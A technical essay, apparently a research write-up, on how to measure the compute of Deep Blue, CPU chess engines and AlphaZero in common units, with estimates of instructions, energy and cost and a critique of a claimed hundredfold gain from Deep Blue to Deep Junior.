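# Converting Deep Blue's chess chips, CPU chess engines and AlphaZero's TPUs into common units of compute

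## Chess machines and the units their work is counted in

Since the late 1990s, the strongest chess machines and programs have matched or beaten the human world champion, using three different kinds of hardware. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match, searched about 200 million positions a second on custom chess chips (Hsu, 1999, *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*). Stockfish, an open-source program that won the 2016 championship for chess engines, searched 60 to 70 million positions a second on a server with ordinary processors (CPUs). AlphaZero, DeepMind's neural-network system, beat Stockfish while searching only 60,000 to 80,000 positions a second on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. The higher speeds for Stockfish and AlphaZero are from Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning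 Algorithm*, and the lower ones, for a later match, are from Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), *AlphaZero*.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told reporters that AlphaZero was "a thousand times more efficient" than handcrafted engines in its amount of brute-force calculation, VentureBeat reported. That is right if calculation is counted in positions, but AlphaZero has to run a deep neural network once for each new position, whereas one of Deep Blue's chips needed about ten clock cycles. Separating the improvement in chess methods from the improvement in computer speed requires measuring the work of Deep Blue, CPU engines and AlphaZero in one unit. The choice of unit affects how much the methods appear to have improved, and can even turn a gain into a loss.

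### Three designs

Deep Blue and Stockfish both descend from a scheme that Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. The program tries each legal move, each reply to it, and so on down to some limit. It then gives each position at the limit a score, called the evaluation, without searching further. Working back from there, it gives each earlier position the highest score among the positions one move later if it is the program's turn, or the lowest if it is the opponent's.

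Alpha-beta search reaches the same answer as a full search with less work. If the opponent has a reply that wins the queen for nothing, the move that allowed it is bad, and the program can skip the other replies. According to Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, with L legal moves in each position and a depth of d plies (a ply is one move by one player), the full tree has about L^d positions at the bottom, and alpha-beta search at its best visits about L^(d/2). For 35 legal moves and six plies, that is about 43,000 positions instead of 1.8 billion. The reduction depends on trying good moves first, and there is none with the worst possible ordering.

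Deep Blue did most of this work on custom chips. General-purpose processors searched the upper part of the tree in software, and the chess chips searched the last few plies, where nearly all the positions are. Each chip had separate circuits for generating all the legal moves at once, evaluating positions and controlling the search. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) note in *Deep Blue* that evaluation in hardware takes essentially the same time however much chess knowledge it includes, whereas every feature added to a software program slows the search. However, the designers could not add new features to a finished chip.

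Stockfish runs the whole search as ordinary code. In the version that AlphaZero played, the evaluation was a weighted sum of handcrafted features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. The program also took shortcuts that give up alpha-beta's guarantee of the same answer as a full search. In null-move pruning, the side that is ahead passes, and if the opponent still cannot recover, the program abandons the line. Late move reductions search the less promising moves to a smaller depth. These shortcuts matter a good deal for any conversion because they change how deep a program can search with a given number of positions. By Regan's figures, alpha-beta search alone multiplies the work by about 6 for each extra ply, and late move reductions can bring that factor below 2. A search of a billion positions reaches about 12 plies at a factor of 6 and about 30 at a factor of 2, though the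 deeper search is much patchier. Deep Blue's team left null-move pruning out of the chips, so position counts are not equivalent even between two machines that both use alpha-beta.

AlphaZero uses a neural network instead of a handcrafted evaluation, and simulated games instead of alpha-beta search. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and a value, which is the expected result of the game. As Silver and colleagues describe the search, each simulated game starts from the current position and moves down the tree, favouring moves that the program has seldom tried, that the network rates as probable and that have led to good values so far. When the program reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds the value to a running average for every move on the path. At the end the program plays the move it has tried most often. Silver and colleagues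 suggest that averaging makes a network usable here because the network's occasional large errors tend to cancel, while alpha-beta search carries the largest error up to the top of the tree.

### The units and what they leave out

A **node** is one position that a search visits, and chess programmers usually quote speed in nodes per second. This unit doesn't measure the work done at each node, and programs count nodes differently. *Nodes per Second*, on the Chessprogramming wiki, lists programs that advance the counter at each call to the search routine, each call to the evaluation, or each move made on the internal board. According to the wiki, the measure is acceptable for comparing versions of one program but should not be used to compare different programs. H. G. Muller, who writes chess engines, said in the forum thread *searching* that there is no standard way to count nodes. Quiescence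 search, in which a program follows captures beyond its depth limit until the position is calm, is one source of the differences. Hsu estimates that it raises the number of positions two to four times, so a counter that skips the extra positions shows a much lower speed for identical work.

An **instruction** is one elementary command to a general-purpose processor; MIPS and TIPS are millions and trillions of instructions per second. Instructions measure computational work more directly than nodes do, but they vary in how much they achieve. A 64-bit processor can hold the squares of a chessboard in a single number, with one bit per square, and Regan shows how a program can then update a rook's reach along a rank in two machine cycles. Older code had to track the limits of each piece in every direction. A million instructions therefore get more of a chess program's work done on a newer processor.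 Histories of the field also switch between instructions and positions without giving a conversion. IBM's *Deep Blue* gives the speed of a 1957 program as 42,000 instructions a second and that of a 1962 program as 1,100 positions a second, so readers can't tell from these figures which was faster.

A chess chip does not execute such instructions. Its **emulation equivalent** is the number of instructions a general-purpose computer would need to reproduce what the chip does. Hsu put this at up to 40,000 per position for Deep Blue's chip. The figure is for a hypothetical program that copies the chip's results position by position. A programmer who wanted only the same playing strength could leave out anything that takes little circuitry but many instructions, and would probably need far fewer in total.

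A **FLOP** is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation, and FLOP/s is the number done per second. The basic step of a neural network is a multiply-and-add, which counts as two FLOP. FLOP are a good measure of a neural network's work but a poor one for classical chess programs, which spend their time on comparisons, table look-ups and whole-number arithmetic. Deep Blue's scores, for example, were pairs of 16-bit integers. The archived encyclopedia article *Deep Blue (chess computer)* lists a speed of 11.38 billion FLOP/s, but that figure can only describe the machine's general-purpose processors, and its chess chips did nearly all the searching.

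The first TPU multiplies 8-bit integers, and its rating is in TOPS, trillions of operations per second. *Transformative AI and Compute* explains in its appendix on metrics that short numbers take less chip area and energy and move faster between memory and processor. An 8-bit operation is therefore less work than a 32-bit FLOP, and there is no natural conversion between them. The appendix also notes that a count of operations leaves out data movement, which often determines how fast a chip runs in practice.

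Measuring energy in **joules** puts every machine on one physical scale and avoids having to define an operation, but it requires deciding which equipment to include. Hsu's figure of one watt for a chess chip excludes the host computer and the cooling. *Estimation*, by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI systems, multiplies the power of the processors by 1.82 for the surrounding server when there is more than one processor, and again by between 1.08 and 1.23 for cooling and other building overheads. Together these factors roughly double the figure. Better transistors also improve the results. Deep Blue's chips searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second with 0.6-micron circuits, and Hsu estimated that a new design with 0.35-micron circuits could reach about 30 million. Gains in energy efficiency therefore come partly from manufacturing, and anyone measuring progress in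 algorithms has to remove that part.

**Dollars** have the same defect and also depend on prices. Most estimates use the purchase price alone. *Transformative AI and Compute* defends this with a rough calculation for an NVIDIA A100 system, which uses about $6,800 of electricity a year and costs $200,000 to $300,000. Custom chips are harder to value because they never had a market price. IBM's team spent three years designing the first version of Deep Blue's chip, and an accountant could assign the cost of that work to one machine, spread it over many hypothetical copies or leave it out.

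The remaining choice is **time on a fixed machine**, which measures how much longer the older program needs to play as well as the newer one on the same computer. This requires no count of operations or transistors. Regan mentions a similar experiment from 2014, in which a new engine on a smartphone decisively beat a ten-year-old engine on hardware fifty times faster, which suggests that the software gain was more than fiftyfold. The method fails for programs that can run only on their own hardware, such as Deep Blue, and it favours whichever program suits the chosen machine. AlphaZero would be very slow on a CPU, and Stockfish cannot use a TPU. Silver and colleagues ran each program on the kind of hardware it was designed for. They wrote that a first-generation TPU is similar in speed to a commercial graphics processor, but that the architectures are "not directly comparable".

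### From rates to gains

Each of these units has a **peak** rate, the most a machine could do in a second, and a **sustained** rate, what it does in real use. Deep Blue's peak was about a billion positions a second and its sustained rate 200 million, by Hsu's account, while Campbell and colleagues give an average of 126 million for the longer searches of the 1997 match. The highest of these figures is about eight times the lowest. Neural-network hardware has a similar gap, and Epoch AI takes 30 to 50 percent of peak as typical for large training runs. Comparing one machine's peak with another's sustained rate introduces an error as large as this gap.

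Comparisons must also separate the compute used in playing from the compute used in training. AlphaZero played on four TPUs, but its network was trained for nine hours on more than 5,000. Training happens once, so its compute is spread over all the moves the network ever makes, whereas playing takes new compute for every move. Handcrafted engines also take compute to develop. According to Regan, their programmers have lately set evaluation weights by massive empirical testing, and comparisons rarely include that compute either.

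Three identities connect the rates to a result:

operations per move = nodes per second × operations per node × seconds per move

joules per move = watts × seconds per move

efficiency gain = resource the older program needs ÷ resource the newer program needs, at equal Elo

Elo is a rating scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their score against each other. A player rated 200 points higher is expected to score just under 76 percent of the points. Only rating differences are meaningful, so ratings from separate groups of players are comparable only when the groups share a reference point.

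An invented example shows how much a comparison depends on the unit. Suppose two programs of equal Elo each search for 60 seconds per move. The older one searches a million nodes per second, uses 2,000 operations per node and draws 50 watts. The newer one searches 10,000 nodes per second, uses a million operations per node and draws 200 watts.

| Per move | Older program | Newer program | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
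| Nodes | 60 million | 600,000 | 100 |
| Operations | 120 billion | 600 billion | 0.2 |
| Joules | 3,000 | 12,000 | 0.25 |

The newer program is a hundred times more efficient than the older one when work is counted in nodes, but five times less efficient when it is counted in operations. Both figures are correct. The newer program needs fewer nodes because it chooses better where to look, but choosing takes more operations per node.

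In practice, the condition of equal Elo is hard to meet. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, so a fair gain requires either slowing AlphaZero down until the scores are even or estimating the result from a curve of strength against thinking time. Silver and colleagues plotted such curves and found that AlphaZero improved more with extra thinking time than Stockfish did, so the gain at one second a move differs from the gain at one minute. They also caution that frequent draws compress Elo differences at the top level of chess. For Deep Blue, the difficulty is a lack of games. The 1997 match had six, and the United States Chess Federation treats any rating based on 25 or fewer as provisional.

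### A present-day convention

Epoch AI compiles figures for hundreds of systems and has a written rule for counting their compute in FLOP. For older systems that worked in integers, it counts each integer operation as a FLOP. It makes no adjustment for number format, so a 16-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one. A fused multiply-add, which a chip performs as a single step, counts as two operations, as it does in manufacturers' performance figures. Some authors count it as one.

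The rule is easy to apply, and its imprecision is tolerable for its purpose because training compute has grown by many powers of ten, and even the entries that Epoch AI grades as "confident" may be off by a factor of three either way. A comparison of two chess machines needs more precision, because a single choice about 8-bit arithmetic shifts the whole result. The rule also assumes that the operations can be listed, which is routine for a neural network, layer by layer. But Deep Blue's chip could form a quick evaluation of an entire board in one clock cycle, and the rule doesn't determine how many operations that was, so the comparison still needs the emulation equivalent.

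Epoch AI's table of training compute gives 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP for AlphaZero but has no value for Deep Blue or for dozens of other early systems. Training compute would be a poor measure of Deep Blue anyway. The same table gives 8.6 × 10^11 FLOP for NeuroChess, a 1994 program that learned its evaluation by training a neural network, so it had a training run to measure. Deep Blue's evaluation recognised about 8,000 features, and Campbell and colleagues report that people created and tuned the large majority of them by hand. One software tool helped by searching for features whose exact weight hardly mattered, and another adjusted the weights for pawns that shelter the king. Almost nothing besides the operations of those two tools would count as training compute. Counting only those would make Deep Blue's computing seem negligible, when it went into 480 chips searching for minutes at a time over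 each move.

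## Deep Blue: 480 chess chips, 1997

Published figures for Deep Blue's speed range from about a billion operations a second to 40 trillion. They vary so widely because Deep Blue did nearly all its chess computation in circuits that executed no instructions, so anyone converting its speed has to decide how many instructions to count for a chip's work on one position.

Deep Blue ran on an IBM RS/6000 SP, a supercomputer with 30 general-purpose processors that each controlled 16 chess chips. Hsu (1999) describes how the processors and chips divided up a 12-ply search. One processor searched the first four plies in software, which multiplied the number of positions by about a thousand. All 30 processors then searched the next four, which multiplied it by another thousand, and the chips searched the last four and did the quiescence search. Software covered two thirds of the depth but less than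 1 percent of the positions, so converting Deep Blue into another unit mostly means converting its chess chips.

### Ten clock cycles

The chip's clock cycle lasted 40 to 50 nanoseconds, and a position took about ten cycles on average, which gives 2 to 2.5 million positions a second.

The chip generates moves with an array of 64 cells, one for each square, wired together along the ways chess pieces move. In one cycle, all the pieces of the side to move send signals to the squares they attack. The signals of rooks, bishops and queens pass through empty squares. An arbitration circuit then selects the most valuable enemy piece that receives a signal. In a second cycle, that piece's square sends signals in every direction from which a piece could capture on it, and the circuit selects the least valuable piece that can do so. Two cycles produce one move, such as a pawn taking a queen, and such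 captures are usually good moves to try first. The chip therefore produces the good move ordering that alpha-beta search needs without taking extra time.

The evaluation circuits work in parallel with the move generator. Fast evaluation takes one cycle. It adds up the values of the pieces on their squares, checks whether a pawn can outrun the enemy king and detects some drawn endgames. The search only tests whether a position is better or worse than a single value, so if the fast score is far enough from that value, the chip skips slow evaluation. Otherwise it runs slow evaluation, which takes 11 cycles. Slow evaluation scans the board one file at a time, looks up values in more than 40 small memories and adds the results. It covers pins, king safety, pawn structure, trapped pieces and many other features. Its circuits fill nearly half of the chip's core.

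In very shallow searches, about half of the positions need slow evaluation, but Hsu reports that the share falls to around 15 percent at realistic depths. A search that tries every legal move spends much of its time on the consequences of blunders. In a 12-ply search of this kind, one side is ahead by more than a pawn in 60 to 90 percent of positions, and details of pawn structure seldom matter in those positions. With a 15 percent share, slow evaluation adds only 0.15 × 11, or about 1.7 cycles, to the average position, so a conversion that assumes a full evaluation for every position overstates the work.

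A general-purpose processor has to do these jobs largely one after another, so some that take the chip almost no time become slow. The move generator works out all the moves to deliver just one. Hsu calls this unacceptable in software, but the chip loses no time because it computes the moves simultaneously. To avoid trying a move twice, the chip recomputes which moves it has already searched, whereas a program would save time by storing that information. A separate circuit detects repeated positions by comparing the current position with each of the last 32, which a program normally does with one look-up in a table. Before the king has castled, the chip also computes separate king-safety scores for castling on either side and for staying in the centre, then combines them.

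### From positions to instructions

Multiplying the 40,000 instructions per position in Hsu's article by the search speeds gives:

one chip: 2.5 million positions/s × 40,000 = 100 billion instructions/s

480 chips at peak: 1 billion positions/s × 40,000 = 40 trillion instructions/s

480 chips, sustained: 200 million positions/s × 40,000 = 8 trillion instructions/s

Hsu had given a lower estimate the year before, of about 10,000 instructions per position, according to *Deep Blue chip talk* (Fotland, 1998), a forum post about his lecture at the Hot Chips conference. That would make the sustained rate 2 trillion instructions a second. Hsu's slides for the lecture, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, help reconcile the two figures. They rate one chip at 25 to 100 billion instructions a second, which is 10,000 to 40,000 instructions per position at 2.5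 million positions a second.

The article gives 40,000 instructions as the most that a position requires in one passage, but treats it as the average in the calculation of 40 trillion. It can hardly be both, because 85 percent of positions skip slow evaluation, the most complicated part of the chip. If a position with slow evaluation takes 40,000 instructions and the average over all positions is 10,000, then slow evaluation takes about 35,000 instructions and everything else about 5,000. Hsu does not give this breakdown, and its plausibility may be a coincidence. Still, 10,000 seems a better estimate of the average, and 40,000 seems to be the maximum.

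At 200 million positions per second, the chips were working at about a fifth of their combined peak. Campbell and colleagues attribute this mainly to the uneven size of the jobs and to the single processor in charge of the search, which could not hand out work fast enough. When a chip had searched more than 8,000 positions (3 to 4 milliseconds of work) without finishing its job, the software stopped it and divided the job into smaller ones. Deep Blue averaged about 100 million positions per second in sharp tactical play and often came close to 200 million in quiet play. Its highest sustained speed in the 1997 match was 330 million.

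Some of those positions were wasted, because a parallel search starts on lines that a sequential search would have skipped based on earlier results. Campbell and colleagues estimate from indirect evidence that the full machine ran at 8 percent efficiency in tactical play and 12 percent in quiet play. Twelve percent of 480 chips is 58 chips, which at full speed would search 115 to 144 million positions a second. So when Deep Blue was searching 200 million positions a second, roughly a third of them were wasted.

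At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue would search 36 billion positions in a three-minute move, which converts to 3.6 × 10^14 to 1.4 × 10^15 instructions. At the match average of 126 million positions a second, the total is 2.3 × 10^14 to 9.1 × 10^14 instructions.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives another estimate, rating Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess, or 3 trillion instructions a second. At 200 million positions a second, that is 15,000 instructions per position, which is inside Hsu's range. At the peak speed of a billion, it is only 3,000, and Moravec doesn't state which speed he assumed. He needed only a rough figure. He had estimated the human brain at 100 million MIPS, and argued that Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of that to chess, which would explain why the match was close.

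In the caption to *Power rating of natural and artificial thinkers*, Moravec (1998) also gives Deep Blue's general-purpose power as only a thousand MIPS. That is too low. The 30 processors ran at 120 or 135 MHz, so together they went through at least 3.6 billion clock cycles a second, and they could complete more than one instruction per cycle. The error hardly shows on Moravec's chart, where each vertical division is a factor of a thousand, but it matters to anyone who uses the caption's figure in a calculation.

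### The LINPACK score

The most precise figure for Deep Blue's speed, its LINPACK score, is also the most misleading. LINPACK is a benchmark that times a computer solving a large system of linear equations, which consists almost entirely of floating-point multiplications and additions. TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, lists Deep Blue in its entry *SP P2SC 120 MHz* at 11.38 billion FLOP/s achieved and 15.36 billion at peak. Deep Blue ranked 259th in June 1997.

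The peak figure confirms that the entry leaves out the chess chips, since 32 general-purpose processors × 120 million cycles per second × 4 operations per cycle is exactly 15.36 billion operations per second. IBM's company history page *Deep Blue* nevertheless gives the score in the same sentence as the 200 million positions a second, as though both described the same work. If they did, Deep Blue would have used 57 floating-point operations on each position, far too few for an evaluation with about 8,000 features.

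At Hsu's figure of 40,000 instructions per position, the chess chips did 8 × 10^12 operations a second, about 700 times the LINPACK score of 1.138 × 10^10. At 10,000 instructions per position, the ratio is 176. The score is a poor guide even to the part of the search that ran in software, because LINPACK measures floating-point arithmetic and chess programs such as Crafty consist mainly of integer code, according to SPEC's benchmark description, *186.crafty*.

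Using the LINPACK score in an efficiency comparison understates Deep Blue's computing power. Any later program that ran on hardware faster than 11 billion FLOP/s would appear to have needed more computing than Deep Blue, and real progress in chess software would look like a decline.

### Two checks on the estimate

Hsu published no instruction count to support his estimates, but his article gives the sizes of the main circuits. The move generator has about 52,400 logic gates, the evaluation function 66,000 and the repetition detector 20,000, totalling 138,400. If every gate did something useful in each of the ten cycles, a position would take 1.38 million gate operations. A 32-bit processor can apply one logical operation to 32 pairs of bits at a time, so a program that used all 32 bits in every instruction would need about 43,000 instructions per position.

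However, most of the gates are idle most of the time. A search makes about one move for each position it visits, so we can count two cycles for the move generator. We can count one cycle of fast evaluation, an average of 1.65 cycles of slow evaluation, and one cycle for the repetition detector. This comes to about 300,000 gate operations, or 9,400 instructions, per position.

The two results are close to Hsu's 40,000 and 10,000, but the agreement is partly luck. No real program could use all 32 bits in every instruction, which makes the true number higher. But a single add instruction replaces about 160 gates in a simple 32-bit adder, which makes it lower. The gate counts also leave out the chip's memories and search control. Still, the check shows that tens of thousands of instructions is a reasonable figure for copying the whole chip and too high for copying only the parts in use.

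The second check compares the chip with chess software. In early 1997, Hsu's team tested a single chip at 70 percent of its normal clock speed, and a hardware bug cut its efficiency to 10 to 20 percent of normal. It therefore ran at 7 to 14 percent of its normal speed, or 140,000 to 350,000 positions a second. Hsu writes that this was about the speed of the fastest commercial chess program on a 180 MHz Pentium Pro PC. Dividing 180 million cycles a second by these rates gives 500 to 1,300 cycles per position. The Pentium Pro can complete at most three instructions per cycle, or 540 MIPS at 180 MHz, so the program used at most 1,500 to 3,900 instructions per position, and probably a good deal fewer.

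Deep Blue's own software seems to have used a similar number of clock cycles per position. Its processors searched fewer than 2 million of the 200 million positions a second, so they had at least 1,800 cycles for each position they searched, but they also used some of those cycles to manage the chips.

The table sets these estimates side by side, each multiplied by 200 million positions a second.

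| Basis | Operations per position | Operations per second | Multiple of LINPACK score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINPACK score (TOP500) | 57 | 1.1 × 10^10 | 1 |
| Commercial program on a Pentium Pro, upper limit | 1,500 to 3,900 | 3 to 8 × 10^11 | 27 to 68 |
| Gates, working cycles only | 9,400 | 1.9 × 10^12 | 165 |
| Hsu's lecture (Fotland) | 10,000 | 2 × 10^12 | 176 |
| Moravec | 15,000 | 3 × 10^12 | 264 |
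| Hsu's article (Hsu) | 40,000 | 8 × 10^12 | 703 |
| Gates, every cycle | 43,000 | 8.7 × 10^12 | 760 |

### Ten games at equal speed

The slowed chip played ten games against two of the top commercial programs on the Pentium Pro and won them all. Both sides searched about the same number of positions a second, so judging by node counts alone, the match should have been even. Hsu concludes with about 95 percent confidence that the chip was at least 200 rating points stronger. The arithmetic roughly supports this. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of 0.76 per game, so the chance of ten straight wins would be 0.76^10, or about 6.4 percent, if no games could be drawn, and lower if they could.

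The team then played 30 more games against commercial programs, using either a single chip or Deep Blue Jr., a smaller machine with 24 chips. Over all 40 games the chess chips scored 95 percent, which Hsu converts into a rating lead of 300 to 500 points, depending on the formula. The later games provide little evidence about play at equal speeds, because Deep Blue Jr. searched 20 to 30 million positions a second.

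Even the first ten games don't measure how much each position the chip searched was worth. Hsu warns that the rating has no bearing on real playing strength, because the commercial programs had serious positional weaknesses that the chips exploited repeatedly. An opponent with the same weaknesses in every game is easier to beat ten times in a row than one that is slightly weaker overall. In Fotland's report of the lecture, Hsu attributed the wins to his team's work to avoid the typical weaknesses of chess computers.

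Results against people also suggest that top-level play required less than Deep Blue's full speed. Deep Blue Jr. scored better than three to one against the grandmasters who worked on the project, and Hsu estimates its rating at over 2700, among the ten best players in the world. The full machine's result against Kasparov corresponds to a rating of about 2875, though from only six games. Deep Blue Jr., with a twentieth of the chips and between a seventh and a tenth of the speed, may therefore have been less than 200 points weaker. Its emulation equivalent was 0.2 to 1.2 trillion instructions a second.

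### For and against the emulation equivalent

The ten games are a good argument for counting emulated instructions instead of nodes. By Hsu's estimates, the slowed chip did the work of 1.4 to 14 billion instructions a second, while the PC could execute at most 540 million. Counting emulated instructions therefore gives the chip an advantage of at least 2.6 times, and possibly 26 or more, whereas counting nodes gives it none. The instruction count correctly shows which side did more work on each position, although we can't confirm the size of the difference from the games.

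The emulation equivalent also counts the evaluation hardware the chip's designers built. A chip that examines thousands of features of a position does more computing per position than a program that only adds up the values of the pieces. Any unit that ignores this difference will treat Deep Blue as a fast version of a PC program.

The main objection is that an emulator has to copy work that a good programmer would avoid, such as the 32 comparisons for detecting a repeated position. It would also recalculate the pawn structure score each time slow evaluation ran, although pawns seldom move and programs usually store the score for reuse. The chip has no transposition table, which stores positions already searched so that a program doesn't search them again when it reaches them by a different order of moves. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that such a table often improves efficiency significantly.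 Deep Blue had one for the software part of its search, but an emulator of the chip would still repeat every search that the chip repeated.

These savings are hard to put into one number. Commercial programs, whose programmers had to keep the instruction count low, used at most 1,500 to 3,900 instructions per position. That range is too low for Deep Blue, because those programs played worse at the same speed. Hsu's figure of 10,000 is probably more than software needed to play as well as Deep Blue, because it includes the avoidable work. A well-written program with the chip's knowledge would probably need a number between these, or roughly 0.3 to 2 trillion instructions a second to match the full machine.

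Moravec rates a machine by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behaviour, so Deep Blue's rating depends on what counts as its behaviour. If that means the score for every position, the computer has to reproduce the whole evaluation, and the rating is close to Hsu's figure. If it means only the choice of good moves, a better program could manage on a smaller computer, and Deep Blue's rating would fall each time chess software improved. A unit defined this second way can't be used to measure improvement in software, because it changes with that improvement.

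For that reason, the strict emulation equivalent is the more useful definition, as long as it is described as the work the hardware did. By this definition, IBM applied 2 to 8 trillion instructions a second to chess. Treating that figure as the amount chess required in 1997 exaggerates the gain from later software. The same choice arises in comparisons with Deep Junior, a later program for ordinary processors, where counting 40,000 instructions per position for Deep Blue instead of 10,000 multiplies the apparent gain by four.

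### Energy

The 480 chess chips drew 480 watts at Hsu's figure of one watt per chip, which is 2.4 microjoules per position at 200 million positions a second. A single chip kept constantly busy used only 0.4 to 0.5 microjoules per position, because it had no idle time. The 2.4 microjoule figure counts idle chips as drawing full power, so the true figure for the chips was probably somewhat lower.

The rest of the machine used far more electricity. IBM's *RS/6000 SP Planning Volume 1, Hardware and Physical Environment* (1999) lists how much electricity customers should provide for each cabinet. A cabinet with 16 of the smaller computers, called thin nodes, and every option installed could draw up to 6,714 watts. Fotland reports that Deep Blue filled two cabinets with 15 nodes each, which would have fit only if nearly all of them were thin nodes. Two full cabinets could draw up to 13.4 kilowatts.

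That maximum allows for four expansion cards per node, at 46 watts each. Deep Blue's chess chips took up two cards per node. If the other two slots were empty, the total would fall to about 10.5 kilowatts, though some nodes may have used them for other equipment. IBM set these planning figures high enough for customers to wire a building safely, so the machine probably drew less power.

The one published power figure for the whole machine is 15 kilowatts. It comes from Kaushik Roy of Purdue University, in a blog post that Malik (2018) quotes in *AI needs power lots of it*. The figure is third-hand and has no derivation, but it is close to the maximum in IBM's guide, especially as Deep Blue also had two external disk arrays.

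| Equipment included | Power | Microjoules per position |
|---|---|---|
| 480 chess chips | 480 W | 2.4 |
| Two cabinets, two cards per node | 10.5 kW | 52 |
| Two cabinets, all options | 13.4 kW | 67 |
| Whole machine, Roy's figure (Malik) | 15 kW | 75 |

The chips did more than 99 percent of the searching using about 3 to 5 percent of the machine's electricity. In a three-minute move, they used 86 kilojoules and the whole machine used 1,900 to 2,700 kilojoules. Neither figure includes cooling.

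A comparison with a modern PC should use the energy of the whole Deep Blue machine, because the chips could not play without their host computers. The energy of the chips alone is better for comparing chess circuits with general-purpose processors. The choice changes the result by a factor of 22 to 31, which is more than the fourfold uncertainty in Hsu's instruction count.

### Money

A price for Deep Blue has to separate the cost of making the hardware from the cost of designing it. The RS/6000 SP had a market price because IBM sold it to ordinary customers, and the cost of making the chess chips can be roughly estimated from their size. According to the Computer History Museum's *Deep Blue custom chess chip, version 2*, each chip had 1.5 million transistors, a quarter as many as a Pentium II, the leading PC processor of the time, so all 480 had as many as 120 Pentium IIs. The comparison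 is rough because the chips' manufacturing process was already old in 1997 and a small production run costs more per chip. Still, it suggests that making the chips cost about as much as the processors for a hundred or so PCs, which is small compared with the price of a supercomputer.

Emulating the chips would have cost far more. At the Pentium Pro's limit of 540 MIPS, 2 trillion instructions a second would have required 3,700 PCs, and 8 trillion would have required nearly 15,000. According to Moravec, the largest experimental supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. Assuming that the $20 million machine he gives as an example did 3 million MIPS, it cost about $7 per MIPS. Emulating Deep Blue would then have cost $13 million by Hsu's lower estimate of the instruction rate and $53 million by the higher one. These costs are hypothetical, and they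 carry over all the uncertainty in the instruction count.

According to Hsu's slides, Deep Blue began in 1985 as a one-person student project and moved to IBM in 1989. Work on the new chip was fully under way from 1992. The first version arrived in 1995, and a major revision followed for the 1997 match. IBM therefore paid for about eight years of development by a small team of specialists, plus the grandmasters who advised them. It used the final chips in one six-game match.

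Dividing the development cost among 480 chips adds about a five-hundredth of it to the cost of each chip, which could easily exceed the cost of making the chip. Hsu planned to spread such costs over more chips. Fotland reports that in 1998 Hsu was negotiating with IBM for the rights to the chip, and in Hsu's 1999 article he announced a company to make a new version for consumers. If the company had sold 100,000 chips, the development cost per chip would have been about 200 times smaller for the same total spending on development.

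IBM's development budget for Deep Blue bought publicity as well as computing. Hsu estimated in his lecture that the publicity was worth $2 billion to the company. An estimate of dollars per position should therefore leave that budget out or show it on a separate line.

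## Deep Junior against Deep Blue: a hundredfold gain from one conversion

In early 2003, Kasparov drew a six-game match in New York with Deep Junior, a commercial chess program running on an ordinary server. Six years earlier, IBM had needed 480 custom chips to beat him. Writers on AI have treated the contrast as evidence of very fast progress in chess software.

In *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*, Luke Muehlhauser asked for comments on a book chapter about the future of AI that he had written with Anna Salamon. According to the draft, Deep Blue played at Kasparov's level in 1997 using about 1.5 TIPS, and Deep Junior did the same in 2003 using only 0.15 TIPS, so chess algorithms had become 100 times more powerful in six years. A reader noticed that 1.5 divided by 0.15 is 10. Deep Junior's figure was wrong. The figure in the source was 15 billion instructions per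 second, or 0.015 TIPS, which does make the ratio 100. The chapter published in 2012 has the corrected figure and the same hundredfold gain.

If the gain is real, it is much larger than the gain from hardware over the same period. *Amending Moore's Law for Embedded Applications* (Anderson, 2004) gives the historical rate of hardware improvement as a factor of four every three years, or 16 in six years. But moving a decimal point did not settle whether the figures for Deep Blue and Deep Junior measure the same thing.

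### Where the figures came from

The passage behind the draft appears to be by Mark Richards and Gary Shaw, two signal-processing engineers. It cites Moravec as saying that Deep Blue was equivalent to a general-purpose processor running at 1 to 3 trillion instructions per second (TIPS), and it gives the peak rate of Deep Junior's computer as about 15 billion instructions per second. It then uses 1.5 TIPS for Deep Blue "for arithmetic convenience", which makes the gain a round hundredfold. Using 1 TIPS would make the gain 67-fold, and using 3 TIPS, Moravec's own rating of Deep Blue, would make it 200-fold.

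Shaw and Richards argue in *Sustaining the Exponential Growth of Embedded Digital Signal Processing Capability* that better algorithms have contributed as much as better hardware over the long run, or more, and that research on algorithms deserves more money. Their abstract lists computer chess as an example but works through a different one, solving a class of equations on a three-dimensional grid. Between 1945 and 1985, successive algorithms cut the number of operations by a factor of about N⁴/60 for a grid with N points on each side, or roughly 300,000 for N = 64.

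That example is a much cleaner measurement than the chess one because the old and new algorithms solve the same equations, and their work is counted in the same kind of operation. Deep Blue and Deep Junior produced different moves on different kinds of hardware, and only Deep Junior did most of its work by executing instructions.

Deep Junior's figure of 15 billion instructions per second is for a real computer. The program's co-author Shay Bushinsky, correcting conflicting reports about the hardware, told ChessBase after the match that it ran on four 1.9 GHz Pentium 4 processors (*Kasparov knows more about Deep Junior than we do*, 2003). Together, these go through 7.6 billion clock cycles per second, so the figure implies about two instructions per cycle. Anderson gives the same figure for the server, counted in Dhrystone instructions. Dhrystone is a small benchmark program, and ratings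 based on it measure how fast a computer runs that program, which can differ a good deal from how fast it runs chess code.

### An emulated rate divided by a peak rate

The 1.5 TIPS for Deep Blue is the speed a general-purpose computer would need to emulate it, while the 0.015 TIPS for Deep Junior is its processors' peak speed. Dividing one by the other introduces two errors, one that raises the ratio and one that lowers it.

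Deep Blue's figure includes avoidable work that an emulator of its chips would have to copy, while Deep Junior's programmers had already left such work out. The comparison therefore overstates the gain.

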